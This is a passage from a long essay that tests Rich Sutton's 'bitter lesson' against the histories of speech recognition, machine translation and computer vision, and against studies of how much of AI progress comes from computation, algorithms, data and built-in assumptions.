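A is the sound and W is a possible sentence. Suppose the sound fits "till" with a probability of 0.003 and "tell" with a probability of 0.002. Suppose also that one sentence in 1,000 starts with "tell" and one in 10,000 with "till". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.000002 for "tell" and 0.0000003 for "till", so the program chooses "tell".

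IBM's researchers first expected to use English grammar to estimate P(W). A linguist in the group promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group used trigrams instead, which predict each word from the two before it. If a collection of text contains "thank you" 1,000 times and "thank you for" 400 times, the estimated probability of "for" after "thank you" is 0.4. Many reasonable sequences never appear in the collection, so the program mixes in estimates from shorter sequences. Jelinek and his colleagues remained sure that grammar would do better, and paid for a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked. Adding parts of speech to the predictions didn't help.

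IBM's method replaced hand-written rules for grammar and for matching sounds, but kept a dictionary that listed the phonemes in each word. Other groups put more linguistics into the same framework. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* describes DECIPHER, a 1980s system, as an attempt to combine linguistic knowledge with hidden Markov models. The change took about fifteen years, from IBM's start in 1972 to the late 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon's new systems also used hidden Markov models. It began with a new idea and a way to train models based on it, but also needed recorded speech and faster computers.

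### From hidden Markov models to neural networks

The next results come from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, which are much harder to transcribe than dictation. According to *Learning string edit distance*, the technology of 1996 got more than 45 percent of words wrong on Switchboard but less than 5 percent when people read aloud. Most of the figures below come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) and later IBM reports. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

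| Year | Type of system | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Hidden Markov model | 43%* |
| 2000 | Hidden Markov model | 19.3% |
| 2004 | Hidden Markov model | 15.2%* |
| 2012 | Hidden Markov model with a deep neural network, 309 hours of training speech | 16.1% |
| 2015 | Hidden Markov model with several neural networks, about 2,000 hours | 8.0% |
| 2017 | The same, with newer networks | 5.5% |
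| 2021 | Neural networks alone, about 2,000 hours | 4.3% |

The asterisks mark results on other test recordings, as Saon (2017), in *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition*, points out.

Neural networks first took over only the part of the system that scores how well a moment of sound fits each state. Hinton and colleagues trained a network and the older statistical method on the same 309 hours of speech, and the network reduced the error rate from 23.6 to 16.1 percent. The older method needed about 2,000 hours and several extra processing steps to reach 17.1. Much of the improvement came from depth. A network with one hidden layer scored 22.4 percent and one with seven layers scored 17.1, although both had about 45 million weights. Researchers had tried networks with a single hidden layer twenty years earlier, when neither the hardware nor the training methods were good enough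 for deeper ones. The hidden Markov model, the pronunciation dictionary and the trigrams all stayed, and an older system supplied the labels that the network learned from.

Later systems also dropped the hidden Markov model and the dictionary. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) describes the 2021 system, which goes straight from sound to pieces of spelling. The system still uses beam search, as Harpy did 45 years earlier. It also has a separate model of likely word sequences, combined with the network through a version of IBM's old formula.

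In 2015 Saon and colleagues cited an estimate that people have an error rate of about 4 percent on this task. They thought reaching this level would probably take several orders of magnitude more training data. Six years later, IBM almost reached it with about the same 2,000 hours of speech. More data had helped between 2012 and 2015, but most of the later improvement must have come from better networks and the computation to train them.

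Switchboard scores somewhat overstate the machines' accuracy. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appear in the training data. On calls between friends and relatives, for which the systems had far less suitable training data, the 2021 error rate was 6.8 percent.

Newer comparisons use many kinds of recording. One of them, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), had tested 86 systems by March 2026. On short English recordings, the best had an average error rate of 5.42 percent. Six of the top ten write their output with a pretrained language model, so their knowledge of likely sentences comes from far more text than IBM had. The leading systems contain no phoneme dictionary, but their designers still make assumptions about sound. Most use a network that includes convolution,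 which builds in the assumption that neighbouring moments belong together.

### Translation by rules and by statistics

Early translation programs worked rather like a student with a grammar book, looking up each word in a dictionary that linguists had written, analysing the sentence, rearranging it by rule and adding the right endings. Systran, one of the most successful, translated Russian for the US Air Force and later several languages for the European Commission. Linguists kept adding entries and exceptions for decades.

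IBM's speech researchers started on translation in 1987. They chose French to English because the Canadian parliament publishes its debates in both languages, though Jelinek says that none of them spoke French. They reused their formula from speech:

best translation = the English sentence E with the highest P(F | E) × P(E)

The program works as if the speaker had thought of an English sentence, E, that was then garbled into the French sentence, F. Translating means recovering E. P(E) is higher when E is good English, and P(F | E) is higher when the two sentences match in meaning.

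The program learned which words correspond by comparing sentences. For example, given the pairs "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower", it first treats "la" and "maison" as equally likely matches for "the". But "la" appears with "the" in both pairs, so the program raises that probability, which leaves "maison" as the likely match for "house". After many rounds with thousands of sentences, it had also learned how many French words each English word tends to produce and where they go. It calculated that "hear" almost always becomes "bravo", because Canadian members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" That rule would work badly outside parliament, and a dictionary-maker would not have written it.

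IBM dropped the dictionary, the grammatical analysis and the rules for rearranging sentences. Its system could learn to translate between any two languages with enough translated text, but the first results were modest. In a 1990 test on 73 sentences, the researchers judged 48 percent of the translations acceptable. In DARPA's 1993 evaluation, IBM's system scored higher than Systran for fluency (0.58 to 0.54) but lower for preserving meaning (0.67 to 0.74). By then IBM's researchers had put some linguistics back, such as reducing French verbs to their basic forms.

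Many linguists thought the statistical approach was mistaken. *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012) quotes Noam Chomsky's 1969 remark that the probability of a sentence is "an entirely useless" notion, and says most experts agreed. A reviewer rejected IBM's first translation paper in 1988 with the comment that "the crude force of computers is not science". The reviewer added, correctly, that the idea dated from 1949, but at that time there were no large digital collections of translated text and no computers able to process them. Data and computation therefore did more than a new idea to start this change, which took about twenty years. Researchers improved the method by translating short phrases instead of single words, and Google Translate stopped using Systran for most languages in 2007.

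### Neural translation and language models

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and another to write the translation from that list. They tested the system on English-to-French translation with BLEU, a score out of 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Their networks scored 34.8, and a phrase-based system that learned from the same collection of translations scored 33.3. The researchers also contributed a trick that had nothing to do with grammar. They fed in the English sentence backwards, which raised the score of a single network from 25.9 to 30.6 because it put the first English words close to the first French ones.

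Also in 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets the network draw on the most relevant words in the original as it produces each word of the translation. Google switched to neural translation in 2016. Its best combination of networks scored 41.2 on the English–French test, compared with 37.0 for the best phrase-based system. In human ratings, the new system closed 58 to 87 percent of the gap between the old one and human translators, depending on the languages.

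Neural translation systems did not need the older method's explicit table of matching words and phrases, or its separate model of good English. They still needed many human translations. The 2014 networks beat the older method with similar data, so their new design was the main cause of the improvement, though training them required graphics processors.

General language models then removed the need for a system designed for translation. They learn mostly from ordinary text in each language, with some translations among it, and follow a request to translate like any other request. In 2024, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners for nine of eleven language pairs at the field's main annual evaluation. A language model can also follow instructions about tone and, unlike a system that translates one sentence at a time, use the rest of a document to work out who "she" is. At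 each step since 1987, designers wrote less linguistic knowledge into the system, which drew on more human text.

### Vision before 2012

Early vision researchers treated seeing as a problem in geometry. Their programs looked for edges (places where brightness changes sharply), joined them into outlines, and tried to match the outlines with models of solid objects. A popular kind of model was the generalized cylinder, the shape made by moving a cross-section along a line. A vase, for example, is a circle that grows and shrinks as it moves upwards. In 1981 Rodney Brooks's program ACRONYM used such shapes to find airliners in aerial photographs. But in ordinary photographs shadows and textures produce edges too, and no simple cylinder describes a bush or a crumpled shirt.

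By about 2000 many researchers had stopped trying to recover whole shapes and looked for small patches that they could recognise again from another angle. David Lowe's scale-invariant feature transform, or SIFT, is the best-known method. It has four main steps:

1. Find spots that stand out from their surroundings, and record the size at which each stands out most.
2. Find the main direction in which brightness changes around each spot, and measure all other directions relative to it.
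3. Divide the area around the spot into a grid of 4 × 4 cells.
4. In each cell, add up how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions.

This produces 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, which stay almost the same if the object turns in the picture, moves closer or gets darker. To recognise objects, researchers counted how many patches of each kind a picture contained and trained a program to use these counts to tell categories apart. The last stage already learned from data, but people had designed the features it used.

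### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues assembled and paid online workers to label. Its annual competition used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and it made an error if none of them was right.

| Year | Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Best entry, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
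| 2011 | Best entry, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up, hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a convolutional network | 15.3% |
| 2014 | Best entry, a deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Best entry, a convolutional network with 152 layers | 3.6% |

Progress with hand-designed features had stalled by the time AlexNet appeared, as Sutton would predict. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, learned its own features from the pixels. Within two years, almost all the leading entrants in the ImageNet competition used convolutional networks. Karpathy tried part of the ImageNet test himself and had an error rate of about 5.1 percent.

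Convolution, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex, assumes that nearby pixels are worth examining together and that a pattern useful in one place will be useful everywhere. If a row of pixels has brightness 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right outputs 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, where the 7 marks the edge. If the edge moves, the 7 moves with it, so the network doesn't have to learn about edges again.

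These assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has about 35,000 weights. If every unit in that layer had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need about 44 billion. AlexNet's training data also included shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, because these changes don't affect what kind of object a photograph shows.

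Convolutional networks were already more than twenty years old in 2012. AlexNet made some useful improvements to training, but the main changes were a far larger set of labelled pictures and the use of two graphics processors, which trained the network in five or six days. If either had been missing, the result would probably have been much less impressive.

Sutton writes that "today all this is discarded", referring to edges, generalized cylinders and SIFT. He is right about generalized cylinders and the features used in recognition. But many of the filters AlexNet learned in its first layer detect edges, so the early researchers had chosen a useful feature, even though nobody needed to build it in. SIFT also remained in use for many years after 2012 in programs that reconstruct a scene from several photographs by finding exactly the same point in each.

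### What general models have absorbed by 2026

After 2012, researchers still trained a separate network for most vision tasks. OpenAI's CLIP showed in 2021 that this was often unnecessary. It learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions, and then classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as a standard 2015 network without using any of ImageNet's 1.2 million training examples. Language models that accept images now describe photographs, read text in them and answer questions about them. Many process images with transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks.

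Vincent Sitzmann of MIT argues that the rest of computer vision will go the same way, with a single network learning to turn what a robot sees into what it does. He applies the bitter lesson to three-dimensional models, which he counts as another hand-made representation. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), an essay from a Brown University laboratory, accepts much of this for simple navigation and picking things up, but objects that people also use vision to measure objects, make films and study animals, none of which requires a robot to act. It also argues that depth is a physical property that instruments can measure, unlike a grammar devised by linguists. Doctors treat a CT scan as raw data, although a computer reconstructs it from X-rays.

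The essay supports its claim that three dimensions are still useful by comparing how much data models need. Image generators train on billions of pictures, but TRELLIS, which generates three-dimensional objects, trained on fewer than a million examples. DUSt3R and VGGT, which reconstruct scenes from photographs, trained on between 8 and 20 million pairs of images and measured points. These comparisons suggest that three-dimensional data is valuable, but they are rough because the models do different jobs, one three-dimensional object contains much more information than one picture, and DUSt3R and VGGT benefited from earlier training on flat images. The essay acknowledges that the advantage still needs proper measurement.

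VGGT, which researchers at Oxford and Meta published in 2025, also complicates the argument over what counts as built in. Older reconstruction programs contain the equations that relate a camera's position to the images it takes, and solve them for each new set of photographs. VGGT is a fairly standard transformer with almost no geometry in its design. It learned to estimate camera positions and depth from examples, and does in seconds what may take the older programs minutes. The three-dimensional knowledge is in its training data, and Sutton's rule against building in discoveries doesn't clearly forbid putting it there.

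Robot hands may be the hardest remaining case. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* says that even the most advanced ones are as clumsy as a dog's jaw or an infant monkey's hand. It says that ordinary video from a single camera will probably never be enough to train better ones, because it does not show in detail how fingers touch objects. The essay predicts that progress will come from combining three-dimensional recordings, simulation and touch sensors.

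## Whether these cases are a fair test

Sutton bases his historical claim on chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He chose these cases in 2019, after their outcomes were known. A list of successes can show that general methods sometimes win, but not how often, because it leaves out the failures. A fair test would also count general methods that had plenty of computation and still lost, and fields where hand-built structure lasted.

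### What the four cases leave out

Genetic programming is a general method that was tried with a lot of computing power but never became a common way to write software. It starts with random programs, keeps those that perform best, and mixes and mutates them over many generations. In 1999 John Koza's group ran it on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium processors. It reinvented several patented electronic circuits. The evolutionary approach has had more success since 2025 in systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, where a language model proposes the changes.

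Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, were the leading neural networks for language until the transformer appeared in 2017. They read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. This shows that a general method can improve with computation and still fall further behind another. It isn't evidence for hand-built knowledge, because both networks are general learners.

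Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about neural networks, points to areas where human understanding achieved more than faster computers, such as factoring large numbers. Suppose a 100-digit number is the product of two 50-digit primes. A computer that tested a billion possible divisors per second would need about 10⁴¹ seconds to find them. If speeds doubled every eighteen months, it would take about 180 years to reduce this to a few hours. The quadratic sieve, which a mathematician devised in 1981, does it in a few hours or less on an ordinary computer. Nielsen also notes that nobody produces operating systems or pocket calculators by training a network. Language models now write a lot of software, but it is still explicit code.

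Weather forecasting is a harder case for Sutton, because its systems are full of hand-written human knowledge and still kept improving with more computation for decades. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of physics for each one. Halving the boxes in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computation. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, report that the American weather agency increased its computing power almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

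Learned models have since caught up. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecasts on most measures, and the main European forecasting centre began running its own learned model in 2025. But these models still depend on the equations, because they train on records of past weather that a physics model helped to reconstruct.

Physicists know the equations for air, but early vision researchers were guessing at how people see. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who similarly thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge of a subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. All four of Sutton's cases fit that description. Chess masters and native speakers know a great deal but can't state most of it precisely. The cases therefore support a narrower rule, that designers should be wary of building in knowledge that experts can't state accurately.

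### Brooks's reply

Brooks's *A Better Lesson*, published a week after Sutton's essay, argued that human ingenuity was as important as before but was applied to different tasks. Instead of writing rules for recognising objects, people designed a network for each problem, chose how to train it, and collected and labelled the data. Brooks called ignoring this work "sleight of hand". He cited a network that had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. He thought a person would never do this, because people know that stop signs are red even when the light changes. A designer could build in a correction for lighting, or pay people to label enough pictures for the network to learn to make it, but in his view both put human knowledge into the system.

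His point about data has held up best. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computation needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection was selected from a far larger part of the web by a program trained to pick the text that most improves a model.

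This is good evidence that preparing data matters, but Patel and Han warn that it may matter less for large models, which have room for low-quality text as well. They also say that better recipes mainly made larger training runs possible, an effect that can't be seen in small models. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that an automated researcher could make many of these improvements by trying different data and testing the results, so the work may not always need people.

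Brooks was less accurate about network design. He expected that a network without convolution would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. By 2020, transformers had matched convolutional networks on large collections of images with a comparable amount of computation. The same basic design now handles text, pictures and speech, so people no longer have to invent a new one for each problem. This weakens his claim that human effort had only moved elsewhere, because an improvement to the transformer can help with almost every problem, while a rule for correcting colours helps only with vision.

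Brooks also expected slowing chips to make Sutton's approach impractical. Some computer architects were telling him that the computation on a single chip, which had doubled every year, might soon take twenty years to double. Chip progress did slow, but the computation used for training kept growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it grew 4.1-fold per year for notable AI models. By Sutton's rule of thumb, a doubling every eighteen months, cheaper computation would account for only about 1.6-fold per year. Developers got most of the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer. Brooks was therefore wrong that the approach would become impractical, but Sutton's explanation also needs changing, because larger budgets can't sustain growth for as long as falling prices can.

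Brooks was right that the largest models would become too expensive for universities. But training a model to match the abilities of older ones now takes much less computation. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked at the smallest models from major developers that could reach a fixed, fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The computation needed to train such a model fell by a factor of 50 in about two years.

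Brooks concluded that researchers should count all the resources a solution uses, including human work and energy. This is reasonable, but hard to do. He compared the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computers use with the 20 watts of a human brain. A reader replied that people need about 10,000 hours to master a skill, and that over that time a brain uses 200 kilowatt-hours, as much as the car's computers use in 80 hours. Brooks answered that children learn many concepts in seconds. The result depends on which kind of learning one chooses, and on whether one counts the resources that evolution used.

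### The hardware lottery

The same chips run models for language, images and proteins, because these models all spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Brooks had worried that engineers would have to design new chips for every new problem. But sharing chips puts ideas that need another kind of calculation at a disadvantage. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

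Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and convolution by the 1980s, but training a deep network was too slow on ordinary processors, which work through instructions mostly in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel. Graphics processors, developed for video games, can do thousands of small calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

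Hand-built AI was also lucky in the tools available to it. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that handle logical expressions well but make neural networks awkward to write. Several of the special computers of the 1980s were also better suited to logic. Some of the early success of hand-written rules may have come from these tools, which supports Sutton's case.

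But the same argument applies to today's winners. Capsule networks, a 2017 design, were meant to fix a weakness of convolution by representing how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that most AI researchers use. Hooker admits that nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on other hardware. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers also influence hardware, because those who write software for a new kind of chip help create a market for it.

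Transformers also suit graphics processors better than LSTMs do, because they can process all the words of a text at once during training. This can't explain the gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured, since they counted calculations, not hours. Some of the gap might exist because researchers have worked more on transformers. They spent years finding the best way to enlarge them, and Gundlach and colleagues say that similar work on LSTMs might narrow the gap.

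### How much of the progress came from computation

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields, and calculated how much of the variation in one goes along with the other:

| Field | Data points | Improvement with ten times the computation | Variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
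| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

These percentages can overstate the contribution of computation, because algorithms improved over the same years as hardware and a calculation like this can credit computation with both. For chess, Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary computer from 1994. That would be impossible if better algorithms had contributed only the remaining 12 percent. The protein figure is even weaker, because only five models in about 200 papers came with enough information.

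Researchers have studied language models in more detail. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, but that growth in computation contributed more to better performance than improved algorithms did.

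Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation, and all of them together saved less than 90 percent, far too little to explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain since 2012. But the benefit of two changes grew with the size of the model. One was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which they estimate was worth a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023. The other was a better division of computation between enlarging the model and training it on more text, worth a factor of 3.7. With everything else they could explain a gain of 3,360. They compare logarithms because such gains multiply:

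log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) = 88%

On this measure, two ideas produced 88 percent of the gain that could be explained. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, points out that the estimate depends on extrapolating results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. His best guess is that better algorithms and data together now reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10 each year, but he would not be surprised by any factor from 2 to 50.

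Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025. They described each model's score s on a test with this equation:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computation) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures improvements that everyone shares, and the developer term captures what one company does better than others. According to the equation, ten times as much computation would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Computation explained only about a third of the differences among all the models, but 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best ones. Shared improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the computation behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates progress at the frontier, because the comparison starts from Llama 2 even though the stronger GPT-4 was already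 available.

Similar-looking estimates can also measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, as measured by the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against using such figures to confirm similar ones for training.

Computation clearly mattered a great deal in all these studies, but its contribution can't be expressed as a single percentage. If the transformer is 7.9 times as efficient at one scale and 29 times at another, the extra gain comes from the idea and the computation together. Sutton can say that the most valuable ideas were those that made better use of more computation, as he would predict. But somebody still had to find them, and the same computers would have achieved much less with LSTMs.

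### What would count against the lesson

Sutton writes that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. Nielsen asks whether this means in 5 years, 20 or 100. He guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997, so someone who wanted to win that year needed chess knowledge. In Sutton's cases, the shift to general methods took about fifteen years in speech and much longer in chess, so a hand-built system that leads for ten years is not evidence against his claim.

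Sutton explains the pattern by the growth of computation, so a limit set in computation would make more sense than one set in years. Suppose a system with built-in knowledge matches a general learner while using a tenth of the computation. Researchers could then train both with 1,000 times as much. If the tenfold advantage shrinks to twofold, the lesson holds as Sutton describes it. If it stays tenfold, the knowledge has not levelled off, and if it grows to twentyfold, the lesson is wrong for that kind of knowledge. Supporters could still dismiss a failed test, because Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods may look worse at small scales and overtake only at larger ones. To rule this out, supporters would have to name the scale in advance.

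A fair test would require specifying which systems count as general. Sutton counts language models as both a positive and a negative example of his "bitter lesson", so neither their success nor their failure could refute it.

### Researchers' commitments

Sutton partly blames the slow acceptance of general methods on researchers' attachment to their own ideas. He says the chess researchers who lost to Deep Blue's approach "were not good losers". Nielsen agrees that people confuse problems they would enjoy understanding with problems that need understanding. But Sutton offers little evidence, and the history is mixed. Slate and Atkin gave up selective search while their program was still winning championships, and IBM's speech group kept its word statistics although its members believed grammar would do better.

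Commitment can also favour general methods. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says OpenAI made a start-up's bet that simple methods would keep improving with scale and, lacking a patron as rich as Google, set up a for-profit company to raise money for more computation. The bet paid off. However, when laboratories give their chips to the ideas they expect to benefit from more computation, most future successes will come from such ideas. The record of those successes won't show whether the other ideas would have failed anyway.

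In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) tried to measure how far computer vision had moved toward Sutton's view. They took about 200 papers from each year of a leading conference in the field, from 2005 to 2024, and gave the titles and abstracts to the language models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model scored every paper from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as whether the paper relied on learning rather than human engineering and whether its method would improve with more computation.

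Scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not. Papers with higher total scores also tended to get more citations, especially in the middle of the 2010s. Among papers from 2015, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15 percent more citations. But the scores explained only 17 percent of the variation in citations that year, and there was no relationship in 2021.

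The rise in learning fits what else is known about computer vision. The other results are less reliable, because no human experts scored the papers for comparison. The scoring instructions defined search to include gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Almost every recent vision paper uses gradient descent, but few abstracts mention it, so the flat scores for search may mean very little. In the example Yousefi and Collins print, a language model gave the original transformer paper 8 out of 10 for search on the grounds that attention could be considered a form of it.

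The three models also showed almost no agreement on whether a paper followed fundamental principles or imitated human cognition and biology. Yousefi and Collins suggest that nearly all the papers followed principles, which would leave few real differences to agree on. Whatever the reason, the study can't show whether vision researchers have become less interested in copying the mind. Citations also don't show that an approach is right, since researchers tend to cite work in the style that is currently popular.

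## When built-in structure helps and when it limits a system

A system with no assumptions could not learn anything, because learning means going beyond the data, and the data never determine how to do that. Even designers who heed Sutton's warning against building in what they know therefore have to decide which assumptions to build in and how firmly.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain this with a bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a program predicts whether the day's bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls tasted. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A program that always predicts T is right three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three and never in one, so averaged over all eight it is right half the time. A program that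 expects each bowl to be like the last gets the same counts, and so do the rest of the 128 possible programs.

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. All learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every way the world could be.

But the average gives every possible history the same weight. If all eight are equally likely, then even after two tasty bowls, the third is as likely to be bad as tasty. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore argue that the theorem's main assumption amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert never justified it. They accept the weaker conclusion that any fixed rule for predicting from data will fail in some situation where another rule would succeed. Every such rule has a bias. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026),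 the main schools of statistics differ only in when they introduce it. Bayesians state their bias at the start, as prior probabilities, while frequentists add theirs along the way, through the hypotheses they choose to test.

A biased learner can still be useful for a very wide range of problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real data contain patterns, so a short program can reproduce the data. Random data almost never contain such patterns. At most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, so the no free lunch theorem averages almost entirely over data with nothing to learn.

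Goldblum and colleagues also tested how far a bias designed for one kind of data carries over to others. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a small picture, and trained a convolutional network on them. The network's built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related was wrong for these pictures, but it still predicted well. They attribute this to neural networks being biased towards simple patterns, which most real data contain. This bias is a weak form of the preference for short programs that defines AIXI.

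The theorem rules out a learner that succeeds in every imaginable world. Nobody needs such a learner, so the theorem doesn't support the case against general intelligence in which Goldfeder and colleagues cited it. It doesn't support a strong reading of Sutton either. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that transformers do have implicit assumptions, and that they work in so many areas because those assumptions suit the problems people care about.

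### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose three models learn the same task from n examples. The numbers are invented, but learning curves often have this shape:

- Wrong structure: error = 0.08 + 0.5 × n^(−0.5)
- General model: error = 0.01 + 2 × n^(−0.4)
- Correct structure: error = 0.01 + 0.5 × n^(−0.4)

| Examples | Wrong structure | General model | Correct structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.136 | 0.042 |
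| 10,000 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.015 |

With 1,000 examples, even a model with the wrong built-in structure beats the general model, because it has less to learn. The two perform equally well at about 3,250 examples. Beyond that the general model does better, because the error of the model with the wrong structure can never fall below 0.08, however much data it has. This is the pattern Sutton describes, in which built-in knowledge helps at first but progress then levels off.

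The model with the correct structure never has a higher error than the general model, which needs (2 / 0.5)^(1/0.4) = 32 times as much data to match it, whatever the size of the data set. This saving matters less as data accumulate, because the gap in error between the two models shrinks from 0.095 at 1,000 examples to 0.015 at 100,000. Wrong structure, by contrast, keeps the error from falling below a fixed level.

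With only 1,000 examples, a researcher can't tell from the scores which kind of assumption they have made, because both kinds beat the general model. They would have to see how the errors change with more data.

The floor exists because the wrong structure rules out the right answer, as Samuel's scoring formula ruled out the trick with the trapped checkers. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) instead recommends soft assumptions, which make some answers more likely without forbidding the others. In a simple example, Goldblum and colleagues fitted a very flexible curve to data but added a penalty for its more complicated terms. The penalty keeps the curve simple when there are few data points, but the data override it when there are many.

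The same approach also worked with two image networks. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, did better on small image datasets, and a larger vision transformer did better on ImageNet. A weighted combination of the two, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, did well on both. A designer who isn't sure about an assumption can therefore often get most of its early benefit without permanently limiting the system.

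### Convolution and vision transformers

The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, has far fewer built-in assumptions about pictures than a convolutional network does. It cuts a picture into square patches and processes them like the words of a sentence, so it even has to learn which patches are next to each other.

Dosovitskiy's team trained both kinds of network on samples from a collection of 300 million labelled pictures, then tested them on ImageNet. With 9 million pictures, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed. With 90 million or more, it did better. Their largest transformer, trained on the whole collection, classified 88.6 percent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, compared with 87.5 percent for the best convolutional network trained on the same data. The transformer also took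 about a quarter as much computation to train.

Later results suggest that convolution is not the wrong structure here, even though this result resembles the crossing in the example above. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion pictures, using as much computation as the big vision transformers. Their best network reached 90.4 percent, about the same as transformers that had used similar amounts. If convolution limits accuracy on this task, nobody has reached that limit. The 2020 result probably depended as much on how well researchers had designed and tuned each network as on the assumption itself.

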